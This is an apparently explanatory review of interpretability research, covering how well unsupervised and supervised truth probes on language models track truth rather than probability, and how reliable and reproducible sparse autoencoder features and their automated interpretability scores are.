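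Within the "Banana" cluster, $b_i$ is always 1, so $u+b_iv$ is constant and subtracting the means removes it. Before division by the standard deviation, the remaining differences are $s_i(d+w)$ in this cluster and $s_i(d-w)$ in the "Shed" cluster. In both clusters, the two values of $s_i$ separate the true answers from the false ones.

The table shows the accuracy of probes on Mistral-7B. The researchers applied Cluster-Norm only during training and tested every probe with the usual normalisation. The last column shows logistic regression trained with labels. The "claims" rows use true and false statements from CommonClaim, a dataset of everyday claims, with and without the Professor Smith instructions.

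| Prompts | Method | Usual normalisation | Cluster-Norm | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random word | PCA variant | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA variant | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Claims, plain | CCS | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Claims, plain | PCA variant | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
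| Claims, professor | CCS | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Claims, professor | PCA variant | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Cluster-Norm recovers most of the accuracy lost to random words, though a clear gap to the supervised probe remains. It also helps CCS in the Alice experiment. But Alice's opinion influenced only a few CCS runs on Mistral-7B, so it alone may not explain their low accuracy. The opinion influenced runs on the other models more often, though less than in the original experiment. On Phi-2, however, the probes did worse with Cluster-Norm.

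Cluster-Norm makes no difference for the claims. Laurito and colleagues see this as a separate problem, in which the prompt leads the model to simulate a more or less knowledgeable speaker. But the supervised probe scores 0.81 with either prompt, so the activations seem to contain about as much linear information about truth in both cases, and the professor prompt may just make truth more prominent.

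The method also works only if the pair averages contain no information about the right answer. Laurito and colleagues report that this seems to hold in practice, but it is doubtful for film reviews. Both copies contain the same review, so the review's sentiment remains in the average. If a cluster contains only positive reviews, $s_i$ is constant within it, and normalisation removes the truth signal along with the distraction. This may explain some of the remaining gap.

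The newest models in these unsupervised experiments date from 2024, and all except Chinchilla have at most 11 billion parameters. The results may differ in the much larger models in use now.

### Truth or probability?

A probe that picks the more probable text in each contrast pair would also satisfy both terms of the CCS loss. One copy is usually more probable than the other, so the probe would be consistent and confident. It would often be right, because people write more true sentences than false ones about simple facts.

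Burns and colleagues have some evidence against this reading. When they put wrongly answered questions before the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. In the encoder of that model, UnifiedQA, which reads the input, CCS accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. In the decoder, which writes the answer, CCS accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as much as the accuracy of the model's answers. The direction CCS found in the encoder therefore represents something other than which output the model finds most likely. The researchers caution, however, that models behaved similarly when the earlier answers were correct, so the unfamiliar format, rather than the false answers, may have lowered accuracy.

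Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested the distinction more directly on LLaMA-2 models. They wrote statements from templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and negated versions with "not". In the 70-billion-parameter model, the truth of the plain statements correlated with their log probability at 0.85. For the negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is still the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in". For statements about the meaning of Spanish words, the correlations were 0.95 for plain statements and −0.89 for negated ones.

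As a control, they trained probes on 10,000 non-factual texts that end in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely one. These probes could recognise true statements about Spanish words, where truth and probability are positively correlated, but did worse than chance on datasets where the correlation is negative. Probes trained on factual statements generalised better, so the models linearly represent something about truth beyond the probability of the text.

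The results for steering are less clear. Marks and Tegmark moved activations along various directions to make the model judge false statements as true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model becomes as confident in the false statements as it is in true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-means direction from plain and negated statements about cities scored 0.85, and the one from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70. They tested both directions on plain statements about Spanish words, where truth and probability are almost perfectly correlated. This may explain why the second score was high, and negated statements would have been a stricter test.

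Their PCA plots also show that a clean separation by truth can be misleading. In the 13-billion-parameter model, "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" statements each separated into true and false, but in opposite directions. A direction for "the first number is larger" would produce this pattern without representing truth. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds of statement separated along the same direction. In the smallest model, statements clustered by surface properties, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". When activations were taken at the full stop, the top components often separated true from false statements, but at the last word they sometimes grouped together all the statements ending in "China".

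*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows how a one-layer transformer that learns to predict text can come to represent truth separately from probability. In the paper's artificial data, true statements tend to occur with other true statements and false ones with false ones, so recognising that a statement is false helps the model predict later text. The network first memorises individual facts, and only much later learns to separate true from false linearly, which lowers its prediction loss. In data like this, a statement's truth also indicates how reliable the rest of the text is, so a probe could pick up either property.

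### How far truth directions generalise

Recent tests use supervised probes, which have an advantage over CCS because labels specify which property to find. If a direction trained with labels stops tracking truth in new circumstances, an unsupervised search has little chance of finding one that works everywhere.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) studied how well true and false statements separate as the text becomes less familiar. The researchers altered statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order, negation or translation, and measured unfamiliarity by average perplexity. On simple, unaltered statements, linear and non-linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B both had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The AUROC fell as perplexity rose, and most of the ten models showed a similar decline.

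The test shows that activations contain less usable information about truth when the text is unusual. It does not show that the truth direction encodes probability, because the researchers trained a new probe on each altered dataset and the changes affected true and false statements alike. The model's own answers about whether the statements were true lost accuracy even faster than the probes did, so the typos may simply have made the statements harder to understand.

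Perplexity also doesn't fully account for the decline. Translation into French or Spanish did not measurably raise perplexity but had a larger effect on AUROC than the other changes. Negation affected neither perplexity nor AUROC. Some exam topics that had high perplexity from the start were also among the most robust.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) examined every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on plain city statements separated true from false almost perfectly in new ones from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4–10, so it consistently ranked false statements above true ones. A direction that tracked how strongly the city and country are associated would give the same result, because "Paris is not in France" names a closely associated pair and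 is false. In the middle layers, the probe began to work on negated statements as well. A researcher who looked only at plain statements would find two clean clusters in both early and middle layers, but only the clusters in the middle layers would reflect truth.

The best evidence for a more general direction comes from arithmetic. At layer 25, probes trained on equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on three kinds of statements about cities (plain, negated and joined by "and"). The equations share almost no vocabulary with these statements, so shared words probably don't explain the result. A direction for association or probability probably doesn't either, because it would fail on the negated statements, and an AUROC near 0 on those would have limited the average to about 0.67.

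These directions transfer poorly to harder tasks. Probes trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three. A probe trained to judge how many of two cities are in a given country scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. The harder tasks also use longer statements, so length may contribute to the failure. The directions also depend on the prompt. For simple city facts, the truth directions found by asking the model whether a statement is correct were almost at right angles to those found from the statement alone, even though both kinds of probe were accurate on their own prompts.

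Even where a truth direction works, it may give confident answers about things the model has never learned. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) tested 16 open models with true statements, false statements and statements about invented entities, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently labelled the invented claims true or false, even though they could abstain when uncertain. CCS would have the same problem, because its confidence loss rewards a definite answer to every question, including those the model cannot answer.

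Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore trained probes with a third category, "neither". Their best method looks for evidence at every token, and it generalised better across the three subjects they tested (cities, medicines and word meanings). The directions for "true" and "false" were far from opposite, which also conflicts with the CCS assumption that the two probabilities always add up to 1. However, all the "neither" statements contain made-up names, so the probes may be recognising them by their unfamiliar spelling. Testing the probes on statements about real but obscure places would show whether they detect missing knowledge or just strange words.

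## Do sparse autoencoder features look meaningful even when the model is random?

Often they do. When researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing, many of the SAE's features still get high interpretability scores. These features mostly respond to one word or a few words. SAEs with partly random dictionaries also score nearly as well as ordinary ones on several standard tests. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a feature represents a concept the model has learned.

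### How automated scoring works

An SAE can have hundreds of thousands of features, too many for people to name by hand. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) use language models to describe them instead. Their procedure runs the model under study on 10 million tokens of text and records where each feature is active. An "explainer" model then receives 40 short passages that activate a feature, with the active tokens highlighted, and writes a description of what they have in common. A "scorer" model uses that description to predict where the feature is active in other passages, and the feature's score reflects how accurate the predictions are.

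The scorer can do one of several tasks. In simulation, it predicts how active the feature is at every token, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the true values. In detection, it judges whether a whole passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the feature is active on those tokens. Fuzzing takes less compute than simulation and gives similar results.

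None of these tasks tests whether the feature represents a concept. Suppose a feature is active only on the word "small", and the explainer describes it that way. The scorer can then answer every fuzzing question by checking whether the marked word is "small". Paulo and colleagues warn that descriptions that only name tokens can score high on fuzzing. Such descriptions tend to score lower on detection if the token is common, because it also appears in many passages that don't activate the feature.

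### Random weights, similar scores

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether the scores depend on what a model has learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several altered versions of each, then scored 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE. The table shows the results for the largest model.

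| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights | Fuzzing score | Spread over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained | High | Grows in later layers |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Trained | Random | Similar | Low |
| Fully re-randomised | Random | Random | Similar | Low |
| Before training | Random | Random | Similar | Low |
| Control | New noise at every occurrence | Trained | Near chance | High |

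The re-randomised weights have the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The "before training" version uses Pythia's initial weights. In the control, a word gets a different random vector each time it occurs, so the network's input contains no information about which word it is.

Only the control scores near chance, even though its weights are trained. It lacks a consistent vector for each token, which the fully random models have despite their untrained weights, so the scores seem to depend mainly on that consistency. On measures of how well the SAE rebuilds the activations, the random and trained models were also generally closer to each other than either was to the control.

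Random models scored clearly lower than trained ones when the models were small, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. This may be partly because the larger models had larger SAEs, which can give more tokens a feature of their own. Heap and colleagues used 64 features for each dimension of the activation, or about 33,000 features for the smallest model and 262,000 for the largest.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high detection scores for SAEs trained on a random version of GPT-2, even though the features did not recur when the researchers repeated the training.

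### Token entropy

The features themselves differ more than their scores do. To measure this, Heap and colleagues took the passages that activate a feature most strongly and added up its activation on each distinct token. Dividing by the total gives each token $t$ a share $p_t$, and the entropy of these shares is

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t.$$

A feature that is active only on the token "small" has an entropy of 0. If half of a feature's activation falls on "Development", a quarter on "Authority" and a quarter on "growth", its entropy is $0.5\times 1+0.25\times 2+0.25\times 2=1.5$ bits. A feature whose activation is split equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

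In trained models, the average entropy rose from layer to layer. In random models, it was usually lower and did not rise in this way, so their features kept responding to one or a few tokens. The control had high entropy throughout because its features had no consistent tokens to respond to.

Entropy and fuzzing scores together distinguish the trained model from the random ones better than either does alone. In the random versions of Pythia-6.9B, features with higher entropy tended to have lower fuzzing scores, so features that responded to many tokens rarely had a good description. The trained model also had features with high entropy and high scores, which are better candidates for concepts but can't be seen in an average score.

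Some of the descriptions are also misleading. One feature of a fully re-randomised model was active on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The explainer described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something, but the passages share only those letters. By contrast, one feature of the trained model was active on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development. The trained model also has single-token features, including one in its first layer that responds mainly to "Security".

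Entropy is only a rough guide to meaning. A feature that is equally active on "small", "Small" and "SMALL" has an entropy of 1.58 bits, slightly more than the example about development, even though it responds to only one word. A feature can also depend on meaning and have an entropy of 0, if it is active only on "train" and only when the word means a vehicle.

### What a random network preserves

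Random networks have features that can be named because they preserve much of the structure of their input. Each token has the same embedding wherever it occurs, and the residual stream carries that embedding through every layer. Heap and colleagues give a more general argument. Suppose the input is a sparse mixture of directions, $x = Dz+\varepsilon$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions, most entries of $z$ are zero and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

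$$Wx=(WD)z+W\varepsilon.$$

The result is a sparse mixture with the same coefficients $z$ and new directions $WD$, so an SAE may still find it.

A random network may also make activations look sparser than its input. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network and trained SAEs on the output. With few active features, the SAEs reconstructed the output almost as well when the input was plain noise as when it was a sparse mixture. The researchers did not determine how much each effect contributes to their main results. The added sparsity could explain good reconstruction, but probably does not by itself explain why a feature would respond to the same word each time.

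On this account, the SAE finds real regularities in the text, which the network passes on whether or not it has learned anything. Someone studying a trained model can use the random version to see how high a score can be when the network has learned nothing.

Several replies in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* blame the scoring. Single-token features are the easiest to describe, so they do well on a score based on the accuracy of descriptions. The replies also point out that Anthropic trained an SAE on a random one-layer model in 2023. That SAE had many single-token features, and the researchers could not make much sense of the others. According to Heap and colleagues, automated scores distinguished trained from random models in that earlier work, which fits the larger gap they found in small models.

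The gap is also clear in chess. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained SAEs on models that predict the next move from a transcript of the game. They listed properties of the board in advance, such as "there is a knight on f3". For each property $g$ in the list $G$, they found the SAE feature $f$ that best detects it, as measured by the F1 score, and averaged the results:

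$$\mathrm{Coverage}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\ \max_f\, F_1(f,g).$$

Heap and colleagues report that SAEs did considerably better on this kind of test with trained models than with random ones. They suggest that language is a special case. Useful concepts in chess need not be rare, but many concepts in language are rare and go with particular words, so a network that merely preserves words also preserves traces of those concepts.

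The tests also count different features. A transcript lists moves without showing the board, so a model has to work out where the pieces are from the whole sequence. Karvonen and colleagues' SAEs also had many features for surface properties, such as the presence of certain tokens. These don't count toward coverage unless they happen to match a property of the board, whereas an automated score counts anything the explainer can describe. Testing language features against a similar list of properties, chosen so that no single word reveals them, might show a gap there too.

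### How reliable are the scores?

The scores also depend on arbitrary choices in the procedure. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure each time. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features. It is 1 if each feature always gets the same score, and values below 0.5 count as poor. The table shows their results for an SAE trained on Pythia-160M.

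| What changed | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the description | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Explainer model | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Random draw of example passages | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Collection the passages came from | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Fuzzing, the main score in Heap and colleagues' study, was unreliable in every case. Even rephrasing a description changed the scores substantially. The low values in the last row are partly expected, since a feature for legal terms should behave differently on program code. But consistency was also poor between two general collections of web text, where this explanation doesn't apply.

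Scores averaged over many features are steadier. The mean detection score ranged only from 0.66 to 0.69 across four text collections. Heap and colleagues compared averages, and their detection scores were also similar for trained and random models, so noise in fuzzing probably doesn't explain their result. Noise is a bigger problem for researchers who use the scores to choose features. When features were ranked by detection score on two random draws of passages, the two top-ten lists overlapped about as much as chance would predict.

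### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and made parts of the SAE random instead. An SAE's encoder determines which inputs activate each feature, and its decoder holds the directions from which it rebuilds the activation. The researchers compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, the directions are random and never change.
- In the nearly frozen decoder, each direction can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
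- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine when features are active are random, and the SAE learns only their thresholds and the decoder.

On Gemma-2-2B, the best baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary SAE. This score is the share of passages for which a language model correctly predicts whether the feature is active, so guessing gives 0.5.

They also scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Sparse probing tests how well a single feature can identify a property such as sentiment. In causal editing, researchers replace some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score averages how often the chosen fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

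These figures come from different baselines, and no baseline matches the ordinary SAE on every measure. The table shows averages over three training runs for one type of SAE at layer 12.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Nearly frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder, uniform directions | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
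| Frozen decoder, directions matched to data | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The baseline with the best probing score is only partly random. The researchers drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so these directions tend to be ones along which the activations vary most. Across two models, three layers and two types of SAE, the ordinary SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

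Some of the close editing scores are also weak evidence about the features. An edit that changes nothing leaves every fact in place, so it scores 0 on one half of the test, 1 on the other, and 0.5 overall. At layer 19, the ordinary SAE scored 0.51 and the baselines 0.49–0.51, so none of them clearly did better than no edit. In Llama-3-8B, one baseline failed to train, with an explained variance of 0 and probing at chance, and it still scored 0.49 on editing. The layer 12 result is more informative because the ordinary SAE and the nearly frozen decoder both scored well above 0.5.

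The interpretability score depends on which inputs activate a feature, and the encoder determines that. Both decoder baselines train their encoders freely, so their features can learn to respond to related inputs even if their directions are random. The frozen encoder is a stricter test, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. That is still a lot for random weights, but with tens of thousands of features, some will respond to related words by chance.

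### How far can a nearly frozen direction turn?

A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. If $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it, both of unit length, training can reach

$$d=0.8\,r+0.6\,u.$$

The new direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $u$. This is large in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about $1/\sqrt{2304}\approx 0.02$. Even the closest of 73,728 random directions would have a similarity of only about 0.09 with a given concept's direction. A nearly frozen decoder can therefore learn a lot about the data.

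Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of a given true direction lying within 37 degrees of any starting point is below $10^{-315}$. That rules out an exact match but not a partial one, and the table above suggests that partial matches matter. With the same kind of random start, explained variance rose from 0.43 to 0.79 and the editing score from 0.56 to 0.73 when the directions could turn. Probing did not improve.

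The researchers also tried tighter limits. At a cosine similarity of 0.95, a direction can turn by only 18 degrees, and its similarity with $u$ is at most 0.31. Explained variance fell to 0.69, probing to 0.64 and editing to 0.68. Editing stays close to the ordinary SAE's 0.72 even though the directions can turn so little, which supports the researchers' view that these tests can't show that an SAE has found the right directions. They also found that 5% of the way through training, an ordinary SAE's directions had changed little, but its explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end.

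### Why frequent patterns get most of the features

Korznikov and colleagues trained four types of SAE on artificial data with known directions. Three types found few of these directions beyond the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, which limits every activation to a fixed number of active features, recovered 43%.

In these data, the most frequent direction is active about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. The most frequent 9% of directions account for about 59% of the times any direction is active, so an SAE can remove most of its error while ignoring the rest. Uneven frequency doesn't fully explain the missed directions, because three of the four SAE types recovered almost none even when every direction was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% in that test, but its advantage may not carry over to language models, because the frozen baselines came close to it on real activations too.

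Single words and short phrases are the most frequent patterns in ordinary text. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, found that many of these occur more than a million times as often as an arbitrary sequence of the same kind. They also found that a public SAE for GPT-2 reconstructed the most common tokens most accurately. They estimate that 35–45% of its features mainly reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. These features may reflect how often the tokens appear in the SAE's training text more than anything interesting the model does.

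Their remedy is to give single-token information its own lookup table, with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The SAE adds the current token's vector to its reconstruction:

$$\hat x = W^{\text{dec}}z+b^{\text{dec}}+W^{\text{lookup}}(t).$$

Each entry starts as the activation that the token $t$ produces when it is the only word in the text, and training then adjusts the entry. The features no longer have to rebuild the token itself, so they can represent what the context adds.

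On GPT-2, tokenized SAEs matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active features. Fewer than 5% of their features responded strongly to any single token. On Pythia-1.4B, replacing layer 12 activations with an SAE's reconstruction raised the prediction loss by 7.6% for an ordinary SAE and 4.5% for a tokenized one, though both were trained only briefly.

Dooms and Wilhelm also rated 20 features from each SAE without knowing which SAE each feature came from. On a complexity scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), the average was 1.7 for an ordinary TopK SAE and 3.0 for the tokenized version. The sample is small and the ratings are subjective. Training tokenized SAEs on a random model would be a useful further test. If single tokens account for most of the random model's high scores, those scores should fall much more than the trained model's.

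The lookup table removes only one surface property. Among the first 25 features of a tokenized SAE, Dooms and Wilhelm found many that respond to pairs of words, pieces of words or nearby punctuation, and only one that they classed as an overall theme, the storylines of films. The table also captures some meaning, because a word like "Security" indicates something about a text's topic. A feature for security in general would then contribute less on the word "Security" itself and more in passages about security that don't use the word.

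## Do the same sparse autoencoder features appear when training is repeated?

When researchers retrain a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the same activations and change only the random seed, typically about 30% to 85% of its features reappear, depending on the type of SAE, its size and the amount of training. In several models, the features that seem to matter most for the model's predictions are among the least likely to reappear, largely because of massive activations, which are extreme values at a few tokens.

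### Repetition as evidence

An SAE starts with random directions, and training adjusts them until the SAE reconstructs activations well. If the model's activations determine a direction, training should arrive at it from almost any starting point. A direction that appears in only one run depends at least partly on where that run started. Repeating the training can reveal this dependence without labels or descriptions.

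Two SAEs store their features in different orders, so researchers match them by direction. Delisle and Tan compare each feature's decoder direction $d_j$ with every decoder direction $d'_\ell$ in the second SAE and take the highest cosine similarity:

$$c_j=\max_\ell \frac{d_j\cdot d'_\ell}{\lVert d_j\rVert\,\lVert d'_\ell\rVert}.$$

They count the feature as shared if $c_j\ge 0.7$, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. Such a match would almost never occur by chance, because in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the closest of 3,072 random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.12.

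Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a stricter rule. They paired each feature in one SAE with exactly one feature in another, and counted the feature as shared if the encoder and decoder directions both had a similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared about 30% of their features. Two with 33,000 features each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42%. The shared fraction fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. Across nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of a run's features appeared in none of the other eight.

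A single training run misses some interpretable features, because a feature that doesn't reappear in another run can still be easy to describe. For example, one feature in Pythia-160M responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted held-out examples with 87% accuracy. Its counterpart in the second run had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to something else.

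The SAEs being compared must also start from different random seeds. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Studies that match Gemma Scope features across layers may therefore overestimate how well the features agree.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*, reporting a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs with suitable design choices. This figure is an average over matched features, so it is not directly comparable with the 30%, which is the share of features above a threshold.

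### The most important features

Delisle and Tan trained several TopK SAEs on each model, with 64 active features per token, and checked how many of the 50 most important features reappeared. They measured a feature's importance by setting it to zero in the SAE's reconstruction and recording how much the model's prediction loss rose. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features failed to reappear, while about 27 would be expected to fail if the 50 were chosen at random.

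The table gives percentages for six of the researchers' ten models. The last two columns come from SAEs trained on activations with the first principal component (PC1) removed.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | All features shared | Top 50 shared | All, PC1 removed | Top 50, PC1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 47.8 | 6.0 | 61.4 | 99.5 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9 | 46.6 | 5.5 | 44.3 | 73.0 |
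| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 66.2 | 39.5 | 68.0 | 94.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2 | 62.9 | 6.0 | 58.7 | 92.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6 | 58.1 | 87.0 | 62.1 | 93.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3 | 58.1 | 92.0 | 60.6 | 94.5 |

The problem doesn't occur in the two Gemma models, in which PC1 is less dominant. It is also confined to the very top of the ranking. In GPT-2, 46% of the top 150 features reappeared, compared with 60% of the top 300.

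### Many ways to rebuild PC1

An SAE can rebuild PC1 with one feature that points along it. It can also use several features that point partly along PC1 and whose other components cancel. Let $v$ be the unit vector along PC1 and $u$ any unit vector at right angles to it, and take the two directions

$$d_{+}=\cos\theta\,v+\sin\theta\,u,\qquad d_{-}=\cos\theta\,v-\sin\theta\,u.$$

For an activation $av$ with $a>0$,

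$$\frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_{+}+d_{-})=av.$$

The reconstruction is exact for every angle $\theta$ below 90 degrees and every choice of $u$, so there are infinitely many perfect solutions. TopK limits how many features are active but not how large their coefficients are, so all these solutions have the same loss. Each run can end with a different $u$. If $\theta$ is 60 degrees and two runs end with perpendicular $u$'s, their features have a similarity of $\cos^2 60^\circ=0.25$, far below 0.7.

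The same example shows why such features can seem important. At 60 degrees, both coefficients equal $a$. Removing one feature leaves a squared error of $a^2$, the same as removing both. Three quarters of that error lies outside PC1, because the removed feature no longer cancels the remaining feature's component along $u$. Delisle and Tan found this effect in real SAEs. In GPT-2, removing only the part of each top-50 feature's contribution outside PC1 did 97.5% as much damage as removing the whole feature.

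They call these features tiles. Each model has between 38 and 106 of them, about 1% of its active dictionary, and at most 2.6% of them reappear in another run. Features with almost no component along PC1 reappear at the usual rate. Half of the models also have one or two features that point mainly along PC1, and these reappear in every run. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active features in the SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B were at least slightly aligned with PC1, which left almost no capacity for anything else.

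If this explanation is right, a penalty on the size of coefficients should make runs agree, because the coefficients of the two tiles add up to $a/\cos\theta$, whereas a single aligned feature needs only $a$. Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to the SAEs for GPT-2, and the share of top-50 features that reappeared rose from 6% to 95% with almost no change in reconstruction. However, the number of features partly aligned with PC1 also rose, from 65 to 1,307. The penalty mostly made different runs learn similar partly aligned features, whereas the two-feature example suggests it would replace the tiles with one aligned feature.

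The share of important features that reappear also depends on how researchers measure importance. Delisle and Tan replaced a feature's value, wherever it was active, with other values it takes when active, instead of setting it to zero. By this measure, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 features reappeared even with ordinary SAEs, but only 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's did.

### Correcting explained variance

PC1 also inflates explained variance, the usual measure of how well an SAE rebuilds activations. Let $w$ be PC1's share of the variance, and let $U$ be the unexplained fraction, which is 1 minus the explained variance. Errors along PC1 and errors at right angles to it add up, so

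$$U_{\text{total}}=w\,U_{\text{PC1}}+(1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}.$$

SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, which makes the first term negligible. This leaves

$$U_{\text{rest}}\approx\frac{U_{\text{total}}}{1-w}.$$

The reported error therefore understates the error outside PC1 by a factor of about $1/(1-w)$. In Qwen-2.5-7B, $w$ is 0.99888, so the factor is about 890. The SAEs leave 0.037% of the total variance unexplained, which is 33% of the variance outside PC1 (0.037% × 890). Delisle and Tan measured both sides of the approximation in nine models, and the two sides agreed to within 0.2%.

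The correction can reverse a comparison between models. The SAEs for Gemma-2-9B leave 6.7% of the total variance unexplained, about 180 times as much as those for Qwen-2.5-7B. But they leave 22% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, compared with 33% for Qwen. The corrected figure is more relevant to concepts, because classifiers can learn almost nothing about topic or sentiment from PC1 alone.

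Many public SAEs are less affected. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, the error outside PC1 is typically 2–5% higher than the reported error, partly because of how their developers prepare the activations. For Gemma Scope 2, a later collection, it is about twice the reported error.

### Training without PC1

To fix this, Delisle and Tan subtract the PC1 component from each activation, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back to the reconstruction. The language model still receives the large values it depends on, but the SAE no longer has to represent them.

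In the models whose most important features had been least reproducible, the share of the top 50 features that reappeared rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside PC1 fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1–5% in the others. For an existing SAE, leaving every feature with a noticeable PC1 component out of the importance ranking was enough to make 77.5–96% of the top 50 reappear without retraining.

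In some models, the corrected rankings are also better at finding features that influence the choice between "is" and "are". The researchers selected five features from each top 50 and tried to switch the model's choice by copying those features' values from a sentence with a different subject. In Pythia-1.4B, this never worked with features from the original ranking, but it worked in 32–38% of cases with features from the corrected rankings. The gains in GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B were under 10 percentage points, and in Gemma-2-2B all the rankings did equally well.

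Removing PC1 barely changed the share of all dictionary features that reappeared, which was still only 44–68%. PC1 explains why the most important features were unstable, but most unstable features have little to do with it.

Other changes to the SAE help more. In Delisle and Tan's tests, SAEs of the older design, with a ReLU and a penalty on coefficient size, shared about 69–85% of all features and at least 95% of the top 50. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes some of the instability to the encoder and decoder being free to change independently, and reports closer agreement between runs with a modified training method.

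### Stable and unstable features

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with the same data in the same order but different starting weights. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a feature with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable.

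The average feature in Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs reappeared in about 75% of runs, compared with 47% in Delisle and Tan's SAEs for the same model. The studies used different layers and dictionary sizes, but the amount of training text probably matters too, since Gerasimov and colleagues used 200 times as many tokens.

A language model then described the features. The table shows how often certain words occurred in the descriptions that predicted their feature's activity reasonably well.

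| Word in the description | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 5.2% |
| "letter" | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 32.0% |

Descriptions of unstable features more often mentioned spelling, capital letters or punctuation, such as "Tor" or "wr" at the start of a word. Stable features more often responded to constructions such as "so as to" or to groups of related words, such as words for peace and calm. Given only the descriptions of 100 features, half of them stable, GPT-5 correctly classified 88 as stable or unstable.

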